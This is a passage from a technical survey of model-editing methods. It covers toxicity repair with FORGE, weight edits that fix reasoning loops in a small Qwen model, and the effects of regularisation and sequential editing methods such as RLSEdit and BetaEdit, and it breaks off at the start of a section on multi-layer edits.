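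The retain set protected other texts much less well. Hsu and colleagues chose a separate set of ordinary texts that the models all classified correctly before the solver ran. Afterwards, the models misclassified between 7% and 16% of them.

### Turning a toxic sentence into constraints

A classifier has one right answer for each text, but a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, many of which would be acceptable. Hsu and colleagues therefore needed a way to decide which tokens should score higher than which others. FORGE does this in three steps, using a separate toxicity classifier that scores any text from 0 to 1.

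First, the model continues a prompt by greedy decoding, and the classifier scores the continuation after every token. The first score above 0.1 marks the onset of toxicity. FORGE then deletes each of the last five tokens in turn to find which deletion lowers the score most. If a continuation ends with "a stupid liar", for example, the score might cross the threshold at "liar" but fall most when "stupid" is deleted, so the repair would take place at "stupid".

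Finally, FORGE takes the model's 30 most likely tokens at that position, tries each one in the text and scores the results. Tokens that keep the score above 0.1 count as toxic, and the others as acceptable. This needs no list of banned words, because a word counts as toxic only if it makes this particular text toxic. The acceptable token with the highest logit becomes $j$, and the few toxic tokens with the highest logits become the targets to suppress. For each target $t$, the edited rows must satisfy

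$$(w_j' - w_t')\cdot h \ge 0.1$$

Other inequalities protect existing behaviour. At positions that FORGE has already repaired in the same text, the leading token must stay at least 0.1 ahead of the runner-up. Similar conditions apply to positions in previously repaired texts and in continuations of 50 neutral prompts on subjects such as weather and geography.

Editing the output head does not change $h$ for a given text, so these inequalities are exactly linear in the head's weights, and a solution satisfies all of them without WARP's repeated approximation. Models such as GPT-2 use the same matrix for the output head and the input embeddings, so the engineer has to give the head its own copy before editing it. Otherwise, the edit would also change $h$.

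### A small problem, but a large edit

GPT-2's output head has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, about 38.6 million in all. FORGE reduces the number of unknowns by restricting the edit to

$$\Delta W = UA$$

where $U$ holds the head's top four left singular vectors and $A$ has four rows of 768 numbers. This leaves 3,072 unknowns. If $u_w$ is token $w$'s row in $U$, the edit changes that token's logit by $u_w\cdot(Ah)$. At any one position, then, the four numbers in $Ah$ determine the change in all 50,257 logits.

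Hsu and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, because the edit cannot distort a rare token's row on its own. But it also means that the edit cannot lower one toxic word without moving the rest of the vocabulary, and it makes the edit much larger. To correct a single shortfall $s$, the smallest low-rank edit and the smallest unrestricted edit have sizes

$$\frac{s}{\|u_j - u_t\|\,\|h\|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt2\,\|h\|}$$

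The squared lengths of all the rows of $U$ add up to only 4, so a typical row is very short. For two typical tokens in GPT-2, the low-rank edit would be roughly a hundred times as large as the unrestricted one. The restriction is not needed for speed either, because a solver can also handle this kind of problem with one unknown per inequality. In the experiments, FORGE's edits changed the output head by 2% to 9% of its size.

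Once an edit satisfies the inequalities, FORGE applies it provisionally, regenerates the whole continuation, and scores its toxicity. If the score has risen by more than 0.02, FORGE restores the old weights, adds the triggering token to a list of tokens to suppress, and tries again. Otherwise it keeps the edit and moves on to the next toxic position, up to 15 repairs per text. This check is useful because the inequalities apply to one position, and a model that avoids an insult there may produce one a few words later.

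### Results on five models

Hsu and colleagues tested FORGE on prompts that mention people's sex or gender. Let $T_g$ be the average toxicity of the continuations for group $g$, and $\bar T$ the average over groups. They measured bias as

$$\sum_g |\bar T - T_g|$$

They repaired each model with a few dozen prompts and tested it on 1,886 others. They also tried a second version of FORGE, which locates and checks repairs the same way but edits feed-forward layers under AlphaEdit's null-space constraint. LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same prompts. Each cell in the table gives the reduction in bias, followed by the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, both in percent.

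| Model | Output-head edit | Null-space edit | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72 / 7 | 94 / 3 | 77 / 27 | 92 / 407 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79 / 7 | 78 / 0.4 | 58 / 108 | 84 / 8,188 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 / 6 | 78 / 0.1 | 57 / 21 | 88 / 3,110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80 / 20 | 99 / 20 | −7 / 69 | 94 / 7,438 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 / 12 | 99 / 11 | 21 / 188 | 97 / 29,620 |

Both versions of FORGE reduced bias by at least 70% in every model, and average toxicity fell by a similar amount. The null-space edit was clearly better on GPT-2 and the Llama models, but the output-head edit was better on the larger Qwen model. Hsu and colleagues link this difference to the depth at which toxic signals concentrate in each model. The null-space edit also raised perplexity less in every model, so the output-head edit usually gave worse results despite its exact margins.

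A 20% rise in perplexity is substantial. In Llama-3.2-1B it means an increase from 17.7 to 21.3, proportionally about twice the damage that ProFS did to GPT-2 medium. The bias score does not measure this damage. It is zero when every group gets equally toxic text, and a model that writes nonsense can also score well, which explains the low bias after full fine-tuning.

Much of the collapse under full fine-tuning seems to come from training for too long. Hsu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and stopped training once perplexity on held-out text had risen by more than 20%. Bias then fell by 83% and perplexity rose by 23%, instead of 407%. The null-space edit still did better on both measures, while the output-head edit raised perplexity less than this version of fine-tuning but also reduced bias less. Hsu and colleagues did not repeat this check on the other four models, where the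 collapse was much worse. They also compared FORGE with removing attention heads from GPT-2, which cut bias by 74%, about as much as the output-head edit, but raised perplexity by 19%.

Only 9 of GPT-2's 42 repair prompts needed a repair. For those nine, FORGE tried 17 edits and rejected one. The other prompts left the weights unchanged, which helps explain why adding prompts never made the output-head version worse, while LoRA's results fluctuated. The 16 accepted edits lowered bias by 72% across nearly 1,900 other prompts. This is useful, but it also suggests that the edits change the model's general word choice, as expected from an edit that affects the whole vocabulary.

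### What the certificates cover

Hsu and colleagues attach three certificates to their repairs. The first covers the toxicity of the whole continuation. If $\phi_m$ is its score after $m$ accepted edits, then

$$\phi_m \le \phi_{m-1} + 0.02, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \phi_m \le \phi_0 + 0.02\,m$$

The certificate allows the score to rise by 0.30 over the maximum of 15 repairs, so a continuation that began at 0.15 could end at 0.45, far above the threshold of 0.1. This did not happen in GPT-2, where all nine repairs ended with no toxic prefix after an average of fewer than two edits each. Comparing each new score with the original score instead of the previous one would limit the total rise to 0.02.

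The second certificate states that the acceptable token leads each suppressed token by at least 0.1 at the repaired position. It holds for the recorded $h$, and every new prompt produces a different vector $h'$. There the lead is only guaranteed to be at least

$$0.1 - \|w_j' - w_t'\|\,\|h' - h\|$$

If the two rows differ by a vector of length 2, the guarantee no longer holds once $h'$ is more than 0.05 away from $h$. The actual radius may be much larger. WARP has a similar guaranteed radius, and in random tests the class first changed at 25 to 400 times that distance. But evidence about new prompts has to come from measurements like those in the table, and Hsu and colleagues leave guarantees for unseen prompts to future work.

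A lead of 0.1 also makes the acceptable token only about 11% more probable than a toxic one, which is enough under greedy decoding but not when a chatbot samples its tokens. If three toxic tokens each trail the acceptable one by exactly 0.1, sampling from these four tokens picks a toxic one 73% of the time. The smallest edit tends to produce such cases because it moves the logits only as far as the constraints require. A margin of about 4.6 would make the acceptable token a hundred times as probable as each toxic one, but it would need a larger edit.

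The third certificate guarantees that the leading token stays the same at the recorded neutral and previously repaired positions, but its probability can still fall. If the probability of the correct next token drops from 90% to 40% and its nearest rival has 36%, the condition still holds, even though the model now predicts the text much worse. Perplexity can therefore rise by 20% while every certificate remains valid.

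All of this also depends on the toxicity classifier, since the same measure of toxicity is used to guide the repairs and to evaluate them. An edit that steers the model towards abuse the classifier doesn't detect would count as a success.

### Repairing reasoning loops

Some faults are hard to describe as a choice between two tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the length limit when it is in "thinking mode", where it writes out its reasoning before answering. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this happened in 93% of attempts with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the model answered only 7.9% of the problems correctly.

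In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, to improve the model's mathematics without gradients. The agent could examine the weights, write code and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It found a direction in which the residual stream moves during loops, then edited 64 columns of the down-projection in each of layers 15 and 19. The edit changed 0.016% of the model's weights, raised the score to 48.1% and reduced the share of answers that reached the limit to 33%.

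*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit an AI agent made by reading raw weights pushes each layer's output along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the input. The edit therefore has the same form as ROME's rank-one edit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) replaced most of the agent's search with a linear programme, which has a linear objective instead of a squared one. This method took about a minute per solve and changed an eighth as many weights.

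Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, wrote the whole repair as an optimisation problem. They ran the unedited model on practice problems and computed a direction $u$ that points towards looping and away from concluding an answer. Let $\mu$ be the average input to a down-projection during loops, and $C$ the second-moment matrix of its inputs during productive reasoning. The edit $P$ should minimise

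$$\gamma\,u^TP\mu + \mathrm{tr}(PCP^T) + \lambda\,(\text{number of changed weights})$$

The first term rewards a push away from looping, and the second penalises changes to the layer's output during productive reasoning. Without the third term, setting the derivative to zero gives a formula much like ROME's:

$$P = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\,u\,(C^{-1}\mu)^T$$

The third term rules out such a formula, because a count of changed weights has no useful derivative. Tree-Ising may only flip a weight's sign, multiply or divide the weight by 2 or 4, or combine a sign flip with doubling, quadrupling or halving. These changes alter few of the bits that store the weight. The method chooses one possible change for each candidate weight, then decides which changes to apply. This problem splits into one part for each of the 1,024 output rows, with 512 yes-or-no decisions in each. Simulated annealing searches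 for a good combination by randomly altering these decisions and gradually accepting fewer of the alterations that make the result worse.

Salloum and Ali tested both edits on MATH-500 under the same conditions. Tree-Ising scored 54.6% and the agent's edit scored 51.7%. They did not rerun the unedited model, so its score of 7.9% is Takehi and colleagues' figure. Salloum and Ali had used 100 of the problems during development, but the gap was about the same on the other 400. They estimate that Tree-Ising cost $0.90, against $312 for the agent's run. The cost comparison favours Tree-Ising because it reused the agent's choice of layers and set its edit's strength at 1.6 times the agent's.

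They also used 128 practice problems to test the formula without the limit on changed weights, and a plain projection scaled to give the same average push against looping.

| Edit | Correct (%) | Reached the limit (%) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit | 52.3 | 25.0 | 130,188 |
| Tree-Ising | 57.0 | 22.7 | 112,630 |
| Formula | 57.8 | 12.5 | 7.0 million |
| Plain projection | 38.3 | 25.0 | 6.9 million |

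The standard error of about 4.4 points is too large to distinguish the first three methods, and the results give no sign that the discrete search solves more problems than the formula. The discrete search does change 62 times fewer stored numbers, but whether this saves space depends on how the engineer stores the edit. The formula's edit can also be stored as two vectors per layer, which take less space than Tree-Ising's list of changes. The projection probably did worse because it has no matrix $C$ to limit its effect on productive reasoning.

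Tree-Ising also worked on the larger Qwen3.5-2B, where it had no agent's edit to copy. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 21.6% to 69.4% under greedy decoding. But the edited model failed 38 of the 285 problems that the original had solved.

The smaller model may have had little need for an edit. Qwen's developers turn thinking mode off by default and warn that the mode can cause loops. In an independent test reported in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026), the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% on MATH-500 with thinking off and the same length limit. With thinking off, the agent's edit lowered the score by 2.2 points. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Takehi and colleagues ran the agent only once for each number of practice batches allowed. With 25 batches instead of 50, the agent reached only 14.1%. Koltcov,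 Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, add that nobody compared the agent's edit with random edits of the same size in that experiment.

Gradient descent can make a similar repair. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned at most 139,750 of the small model's weights for two to nine minutes. At the full length limit, the fine-tuned model scored about 46%, compared with 52% for the agent's edit. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the fine-tuned model scored 39.5%, compared with 6.7% for the agent's edit. Combining the agent's edit with a half-strength version of the fine-tuned edit raised the score at the full limit to 62.2%.

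## What regularisation does, and what happens when edits accumulate

Regularisation is a general term for anything that limits an edit. Here it covers the ridge penalty on the edit's size, the penalty on changes to retained outputs (the retain penalty) and the null-space constraint. Papers often don't distinguish between the three, but an edit can do well on one and badly on another.

### A small edit can be less local

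Take again the forget key $k = (1, 0)$ and the retain key $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, with a requested change $d$ of length 1. With equal weights on the two keys, the objective is

$$\min_P \; \|Pk - d\|^2 + \|Pq\|^2 + \mu\|P\|^2$$

and its solution is $P = d\,k^T(kk^T + qq^T + \mu I)^{-1}$. Multiplying this out gives the share of $d$ that each key receives:

$$k:\ \frac{0.64 + \mu}{0.64 + 2\mu + \mu^2} \qquad\qquad q:\ \frac{0.6\,\mu}{0.64 + 2\mu + \mu^2}$$

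The table compares this solution with two others, one that drops the retain penalty and one that replaces it with a null-space constraint.

| Protection | Ridge penalty $\mu$ | $k$ receives (%) | $q$ receives (%) | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge only | near 0 | 100 | 60 | 1.00 |
| | 0.1 | 91 | 55 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 50 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Ridge and retain penalty | near 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.25 |
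| | 0.1 | 87 | 7 | 1.04 |
| | 1 | 45 | 16 | 0.47 |
| Ridge and null-space constraint | near 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.25 |
| | 0.1 | 86 | 0 | 1.08 |
| | 1 | 39 | 0 | 0.49 |

A smaller edit can affect other inputs more. The smallest edit that gives $k$ the full change also gives $q$ 60% of that change, and the smallest that does so without changing $q$ is 25% larger. With a retain penalty, raising $\mu$ from 0.1 to 1 more than halves the size of the edit but more than doubles the change to $q$.

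The edit without a leak multiplies each key by the row $(1, -0.75)$, whose second entry serves only to cancel the response to $q$. A ridge penalty penalises the size of that entry, so the cancellation becomes incomplete. Relative to the change in $k$, the leak is $0.6\mu/(0.64 + \mu)$, which rises from zero towards 0.6, the overlap between the keys, as $\mu$ grows. A very large penalty reduces the leak in absolute terms, but only by shrinking the whole edit. At $\mu = 10$, $q$ receives 5% of the intended change and $k$ only 9%.

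### Why a ridge penalty is still useful

The example assumes that the engineer has recorded the right retain key. In practice the recorded keys are a sample, and later texts will produce slightly different ones. Suppose that each of $r$ retain keys differs from its recorded version by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every entry. If the matrix $N$ holds the noise, the expected damage is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P(X_r + N)\|^2 = \|PX_r\|^2 + r\sigma^2\|P\|^2$$

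The second term is a ridge penalty. It equals the expected extra damage from keys that differ from those in the sample, so the penalty should be larger when the sample is noisier or less complete.

The penalty matters most when a forget key $k$ and a retain key $q$ are nearly parallel. With $q = (0.98, 0.2)$, the edit that satisfies both conditions exactly uses the row $(1, -4.9)$. An unrecorded key pointing along this row would receive five times the requested change. A ridge penalty of 0.1 reduces the row's length from 5 to just under 1, but $k$ then receives only 56% of the requested change, and $q$ receives 39% instead of none.

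Batorski and colleagues measured how the ridge penalty affects GROM, their method for unlearning whole texts, on the larger test with invented authors. They set $\mu$ to a fraction $\rho$ of the average diagonal entry of the matrix built from the keys. That average is 1 in the first example above, so $\mu$ and $\rho$ are equal there.

| $\rho$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
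| Forgetting | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.838 | 0.758 |
| Utility | 0.564 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.603 | 0.596 | 0.595 |
| Average of the two | 0.741 | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.717 | 0.677 |

They conclude that the ridge penalty is a numerical safeguard and needs no tuning, because the average moves by only 0.005 between $\rho = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$. But over that range utility rose by 0.039 and forgetting fell by 0.033, changes that largely cancel in the average. Both are larger than the differences between repeated runs (0.014 and 0.002 respectively), and at $\rho = 0.1$ utility was back at the unedited model's level of 0.601. An engineer who cares more about one measure than the other therefore has a reason to tune the penalty.

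The ridge penalty could not replace the retain penalty. With $\rho$ fixed at 0.03, cutting the retain weight from 100 to 10 lowered utility from 0.585 to 0.036. The average score stayed within 0.03 of its best value for retain weights between 50 and 200.

### Why errors build up

Most of the results so far come from applying one edit, or one batch of edits, to an unedited model. A company that receives deletion requests every week would have to edit the same model many times. This is called sequential editing, and it fails in ways that do not appear after a single edit.

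One problem is that the weights grow. If the successive edits are $P_1, \ldots, P_t$, the squared size of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_i P_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|P_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\langle P_i, P_j\rangle$$

where $\langle P_i, P_j\rangle$ measures how far two edits point the same way. If 10,000 edits of equal size are all perpendicular, the total change is 100 times the size of one edit. If they all point the same way, it is 10,000 times. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked the matrices that MEMIT and AlphaEdit change in Llama-3-8B over 10,000 edits. Under MEMIT they grew to more than ten times their original size, and under AlphaEdit to twice their original size, while the matrices in unedited layers stayed the same. The size rose with every single edit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the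 same steady growth in GPT-2 XL with four editing methods, although the model's average activations became smaller. Growth alone does not prove harm, but an edited layer adds its output directly to the residual stream, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they saw in training.

The retained statistics also go out of date. A sample of ordinary text taken before the first edit doesn't cover the facts changed since, so the next edit can disturb them. If the engineer edits several layers, the recorded keys also become outdated, because each edit to a lower layer changes the keys in the layers above it.

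Hard constraints reduce the number of directions available for later edits. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, and protecting one earlier key exactly removes one direction. Protecting 10,000 edited facts could therefore leave fewer than a third of the directions free, before any protection for ordinary text. A single edit that records a key at every token of a book could use up every direction.

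### One objective for the whole sequence

RLSEdit, the recursive least-squares editor that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, treats all the edits as a single regression that gains new data over time. Let the columns of $K_i$ and $V_i$ be the keys and target values of batch $i$, let $W_0$ be the original matrix, and let $K_a$ hold keys from ordinary text. After $t$ batches the weights should minimise

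$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i - V_i\|^2 + \lambda^2\|W - W_0\|^2 + \gamma^2\|(W - W_0)K_a\|^2$$

The second term is a ridge penalty on the total drift, and the third is a retain penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation of the form $W_tS_t = T_t$, where

$$S_t = \lambda^2 I + \gamma^2K_aK_a^T + \sum_{i=1}^{t}K_iK_i^T$$

and each new batch adds $V_tK_t^T$ to $T_t$. Therefore $W_tS_t = W_{t-1}S_{t-1} + V_tK_t^T$. Replacing $S_{t-1}$ by $S_t - K_tK_t^T$ and rearranging gives the update

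$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (V_t - W_{t-1}K_t)\,K_t^T S_t^{-1}$$

The bracket is the error that the current matrix still makes on the new batch. The rest has the form of MEMIT's formula, but unlike in repeated runs of MEMIT, the matrix $S_t$ includes the keys of every earlier edit, and both penalties measure the distance from the original weights. If a method penalises only the distance from its own previous step, a thousand steps with small penalties can move the weights far from their original values. RLSEdit also gives the same result as solving for all the batches at once, so the order of the edits makes no difference when the keys and targets are fixed.

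Wang and colleagues present hard-constraint editors as limits of this objective. Giving the current fact an infinite weight produces a hard write, as in ROME. Letting $\gamma$ tend to infinity produces hard preservation, as in null-space editing, and letting $\lambda$ tend to infinity freezes the model. The two-key examples show when the choice matters. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the percentages of the requested change are:

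| | $q = (0.6, 0.8)$: $k$ receives | $q$ receives | $q = (0.98, 0.2)$: $k$ receives | $q$ receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard write | 100 | 8 | 100 | 70 |
| Both soft | 87 | 7 | 56 | 39 |
| Hard preservation | 86 | 0 | 29 | 0 |

The three approaches give nearly the same result when the keys are clearly different. When the keys almost coincide, a hard write damages the retained fact, hard preservation barely makes the edit, and the soft version makes a partial edit and does some damage to the retained fact.

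Soft penalties do not cap the damage from an endless stream of edits. If $R_t = V_t - W_{t-1}K_t$ is the error on batch $t$ before the update, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\|(W_T - W_0)K_a\| \le \frac1\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|R_t\|$$

The right-hand side grows with every batch. With fixed $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, the weights tend towards the best fit to the edits alone, because the penalties count for less as more edits enter the sum. To keep the same protection, $\lambda^2$ and $\gamma^2$ must grow in proportion to the number of edits. This analysis assumes that the statistics of the edits stabilise over time, which may not be true of real requests.

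In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, and the percentage in which it still preferred the true answer for related subjects.

| Model | Method | Original wording | Rephrased | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
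| | AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| | MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| | MEMIT | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |

RLSEdit has a large lead on Llama but only matches AlphaEdit on Qwen, so whether soft constraints are better depends on the model. MEMIT does little better than guessing on either model.

RLSEdit also loses some of its early edits. After all 10,000 edits, the success rate on Llama was 81.3% for the first 4,000 facts and 71.2% for the first 500. The other methods lost more. The objective weights every fact equally, so the loss must come from something else. The targets are a likely cause, because an output vector that produced the right answer in the model after 500 edits may not do so after 10,000.

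The ridge penalty on drift helped a little on Llama, where removing it lowered the success rate from 89.9% to 87.0%, but Qwen did best without it. The retain penalty mattered for both models. Removing it can leave $S_t$ close to singular, so that small errors in the keys cause large errors in the weights. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the strength of both penalties for each new model with a small trial run.

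*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) extends ridge regression to between 17,000 and 20,000 edits, in steps of 100. Its method, StableEdit, also normalises the quantities that go into each update, using statistics it tracks over the whole sequence.

### How a null-space constraint leaks

AlphaEdit also deteriorates as edits accumulate, even though its projection is meant to stop each edit, and therefore any sum of edits, from changing the outputs for retained keys. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that the retained keys have nonzero components even in the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free, so each edit changes the retained outputs slightly. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the paper found that the total change kept growing and often exceeded the change caused by MEMIT, which has no projection.

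AlphaEdit can do worse than MEMIT, despite its stricter constraint, because it omits the penalty on changes to retained outputs. Its derivation drops the penalty because the projection should make it zero. As a result, nothing discourages changes to retained outputs within the directions AlphaEdit treats as free. MEMIT's penalty covers every direction, including those in which retained inputs have only small components.

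BetaEdit puts the retain penalty back and keeps the projection. Let $C_t$ combine the second-moment matrix of the ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight, with the keys of all earlier edits. For new keys $K_t$ with remaining errors $R_t$, the edit is

$$P_t = R_tK_t^T\Pi_t\,\big(\eta I + (K_tK_t^T + C_t)\,\Pi_t\big)^{-1}$$

where $\eta$ is a ridge penalty and $\Pi_t$ projects onto the weakest directions of $C_t$. The projection now protects earlier edits as well as ordinary text. Recomputing it after each edit would be slow, so Liu and colleagues do so every 1,000 edits.

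Including the keys of earlier edits was already known to help, and it protects the model's general abilities as well as the earlier facts. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the extra keys push each new edit away from directions that earlier edits have used, so the edits are closer to perpendicular and their sum stays smaller. They prove this for sequences in which no two edits point in opposite directions. They also tried to get the same benefit by making each edit smaller, either by doubling MEMIT's retain weight, replacing the earlier keys with random ones, or setting the smallest entries of each edit to zero. All three reduced the total change to the weights somewhat but made the edits less successful. As in the two-key example, the direction of an edit mattered as well as its size.

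The main test applied edits one at a time. The table shows how often, in percent, the new answer was the model's top choice on CounterFact. In this test, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also had access to the keys of earlier edits.

| Edits | Llama-3-8B: MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit | GPT-J: MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
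| 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit is the only one of the three methods that still works after 10,000 edits in both models, but it does considerable damage. In Llama, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by more than half, from 21.8% to 10.2%. MMLU, the general exam, is a poor measure of damage to GPT-J, because that model scores no better than chance even after a few hundred edits.

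AlphaEdit's score of zero is far below the 66.8% that Wang and colleagues reported after the same number of edits to Llama-3-8B. Part of the gap comes from a stricter measure of success, but batching probably matters more. Wang and colleagues made the edits in 100 batches of 100 facts, and solving for a whole batch at once resolves conflicts between the facts in it. Liu and colleagues solved for one fact at a time, 10,000 times. An engineer who can let requests pile up for a few weeks may get a better model by processing them together than by processing each on arrival.

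Both additions in BetaEdit proved necessary on Llama. Success after 5,000 edits was zero without the retain penalty, and also zero with a projection that covered only the original knowledge. The second failure is surprising because MEMIT, which also uses a retain penalty and the earlier keys but no projection, reached 87.1%. A fixed null-space constraint therefore seems to have lowered success, although the two methods may have used different penalty weights. When Liu and colleagues added their regularly updated projection to MEMIT and two similar editors, all three still worked after 10,000 edits.

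These results also depend on each edit having a distinctive key. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with keys taken from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", rather than the last token of the subject's name. After 300 edits, success on Llama was 54.7% instead of 96.8%, and by 2,000 edits the model had collapsed. Unlearning methods such as GROM may have the same problem if applied repeatedly, because they take keys from every position in a text.

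*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides the work the other way. It protects ordinary text with a soft penalty, weighted by how heavily the text uses each direction, and reserves the projection for earlier edits. Starting with every direction free leaves more room than AlphaEdit has. ManiEdit also chooses keys that stand out from ordinary text. If $C$ is the second-moment matrix of that text, the least damage that a change $d$ at key $k$ can do to it is

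$$\frac{\|d\|^2}{k^TC^{-1}k}$$

so an unusual key is cheaper to edit. After 500 long passages, edited one at a time into Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on three language tests stayed within about one percentage point of the original, while two competing methods had fallen to nearly zero after 100. The protection of earlier edits is less strict than it appears, however. The method solves for an edit of the form $P\Pi$ but then adds $P$ itself to the weights, and $P$ can still change the outputs for earlier keys.

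### Protecting predictions instead of layer outputs

All these methods preserve the output of a single layer, which is often stricter than necessary. For example, if an edit to the output head adds 3 to every logit, the softmax probabilities stay exactly the same, but a null-space constraint would forbid that edit on retained keys.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, define protection by the effect on the model's performance. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights the engineer may change, and $\theta_0$ their original values, the problem is

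$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{dist}\big(L_{\text{cap}}(\theta),\, L_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $L_{\text{edit}}$ is the error on the edits and $L_{\text{cap}}$ the error on a reference set that stands for the model's general capabilities. Near the original weights, they approximate the constraint by

$$(\theta - \theta_0)^T\,G\,(\theta - \theta_0) \le \varepsilon$$

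The matrix $G$ measures curvature, or how sharply the distance rises when the weights move in a given direction. Large networks typically have a few sharp directions and very many flat ones, and CrispEdit confines the edit to the flat ones.

The simplest version of this approximation works only if $\theta_0$ is a minimum of $L_{\text{cap}}$, because otherwise the error also changes in proportion to the edit. Language models rarely reach such a minimum in training. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure distance with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the proportional part. For the usual training loss, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new predicted probabilities differ from the old ones. The constraint then limits how much the predictions change, whether or not the original predictions were correct.

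CrispEdit proves that every edit AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows in a layer also has zero curvature, because the predictions on the reference set cannot change if the layer's outputs there do not. The logit example shows that some zero-curvature edits do change the layer's outputs, so CrispEdit can edit in more directions. The proof concerns exact null spaces, but in practice both methods rely on thresholds. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of AlphaEdit's constraint. An edit that satisfies it exactly keeps the retained outputs the same however large the edit is, whereas a zero-curvature direction may be flat only near the original weights.

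$G$ is too large to store, because GPT-J's down-projection has 67 million entries and $G$ would have about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$. Ikram and colleagues instead use K-FAC, an established approximation that builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices. One describes the inputs to the layer, much like the second-moment matrix in MEMIT, and the other describes how sensitive the loss is to the layer's outputs. The estimated curvature of a change is the product of the two, so an edit can be safe either because ordinary text rarely produces inputs in the edit's input direction or because changes in its output direction have little effect on later layers. AlphaEdit takes only the inputs into account.

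CrispEdit edits the weights by gradient descent, and at each step it removes the part of the gradient that lies in the sharp directions. This method is not closed-form, but it can change several layers at once and fit the model's actual text. Once the curvature statistics have been computed, 3,000 edits take six minutes on an A40 GPU. Ikram and colleagues report that general capabilities, including mathematics and instruction following, fell by less than 1% on average in tests where the model had to write its answers without help.

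### One hundred passages in one model

The long experiments above did not test the removal of memorised text. Hakimi and colleagues did, using Output Vector Editing (OVE), which rewrites the output vectors of a few neurons for each passage. They suppressed 100 passages that OLMo-7B could recite, one after another, without restoring the weights between edits, in three random orders. Before editing, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.59.

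| Method | Rise in perplexity after 50 passages | After 100 | Range over the three orders | Passages still recoverable after 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, 5 updates per passage | 1.30 | 52.88 | 1.51 to 107.65 | 3.7 |
| OVE, up to 20 updates | 3.21 | 255.17 | 8.14 to 747.42 | 0.3 |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.10 | 1.24 to 2.60 | 26.0 |

The smaller version of OVE did modest damage after 50 passages, lowering accuracy on three general tests by at most 2.2 percentage points. After 100, average accuracy on factual questions had fallen by 15.3 points. Tests of single edits did not reveal this problem, since accuracy on the same three general tests changed by less than 0.4 points when Hakimi and colleagues restored the weights after each passage.

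The results depended heavily on the order of the passages, which the averages don't show. With five updates per passage, perplexity rose by only 1.51 in one order and by 107.65 in another order of the same 100 passages. Three orders are too few to estimate how often such a large increase occurs, so a company could not rely on avoiding it.

REVS was much more stable, though it left a quarter of the passages recoverable. After 100 passages its many small updates had moved the weights by a total distance of 3.3, compared with 13.8 for OVE with five updates and 24.5 with twenty.

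The damage can suddenly accelerate, possibly because OVE's formula sets the target change at about 20 times the neuron's current effect on the token. If one edit leaves a neuron with a very large output vector, a later edit to the same neuron may start from a larger effect and therefore have a larger target change. This growth compounds and depends on the order of the passages. RLSEdit's penalty on the total distance from the original weights would counteract it, but OVE's formula has no such term.

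## Editing one layer or several

The editing formulas set the output of one matrix, but the text a model generates depends on all its layers. Methods differ in how many layers they edit and how deep in the model those layers are.

### What happens after the edited layer

Suppose an edit $P$ changes the down-projection in layer $l$, where the input is $x$. The final residual stream of the edited model is

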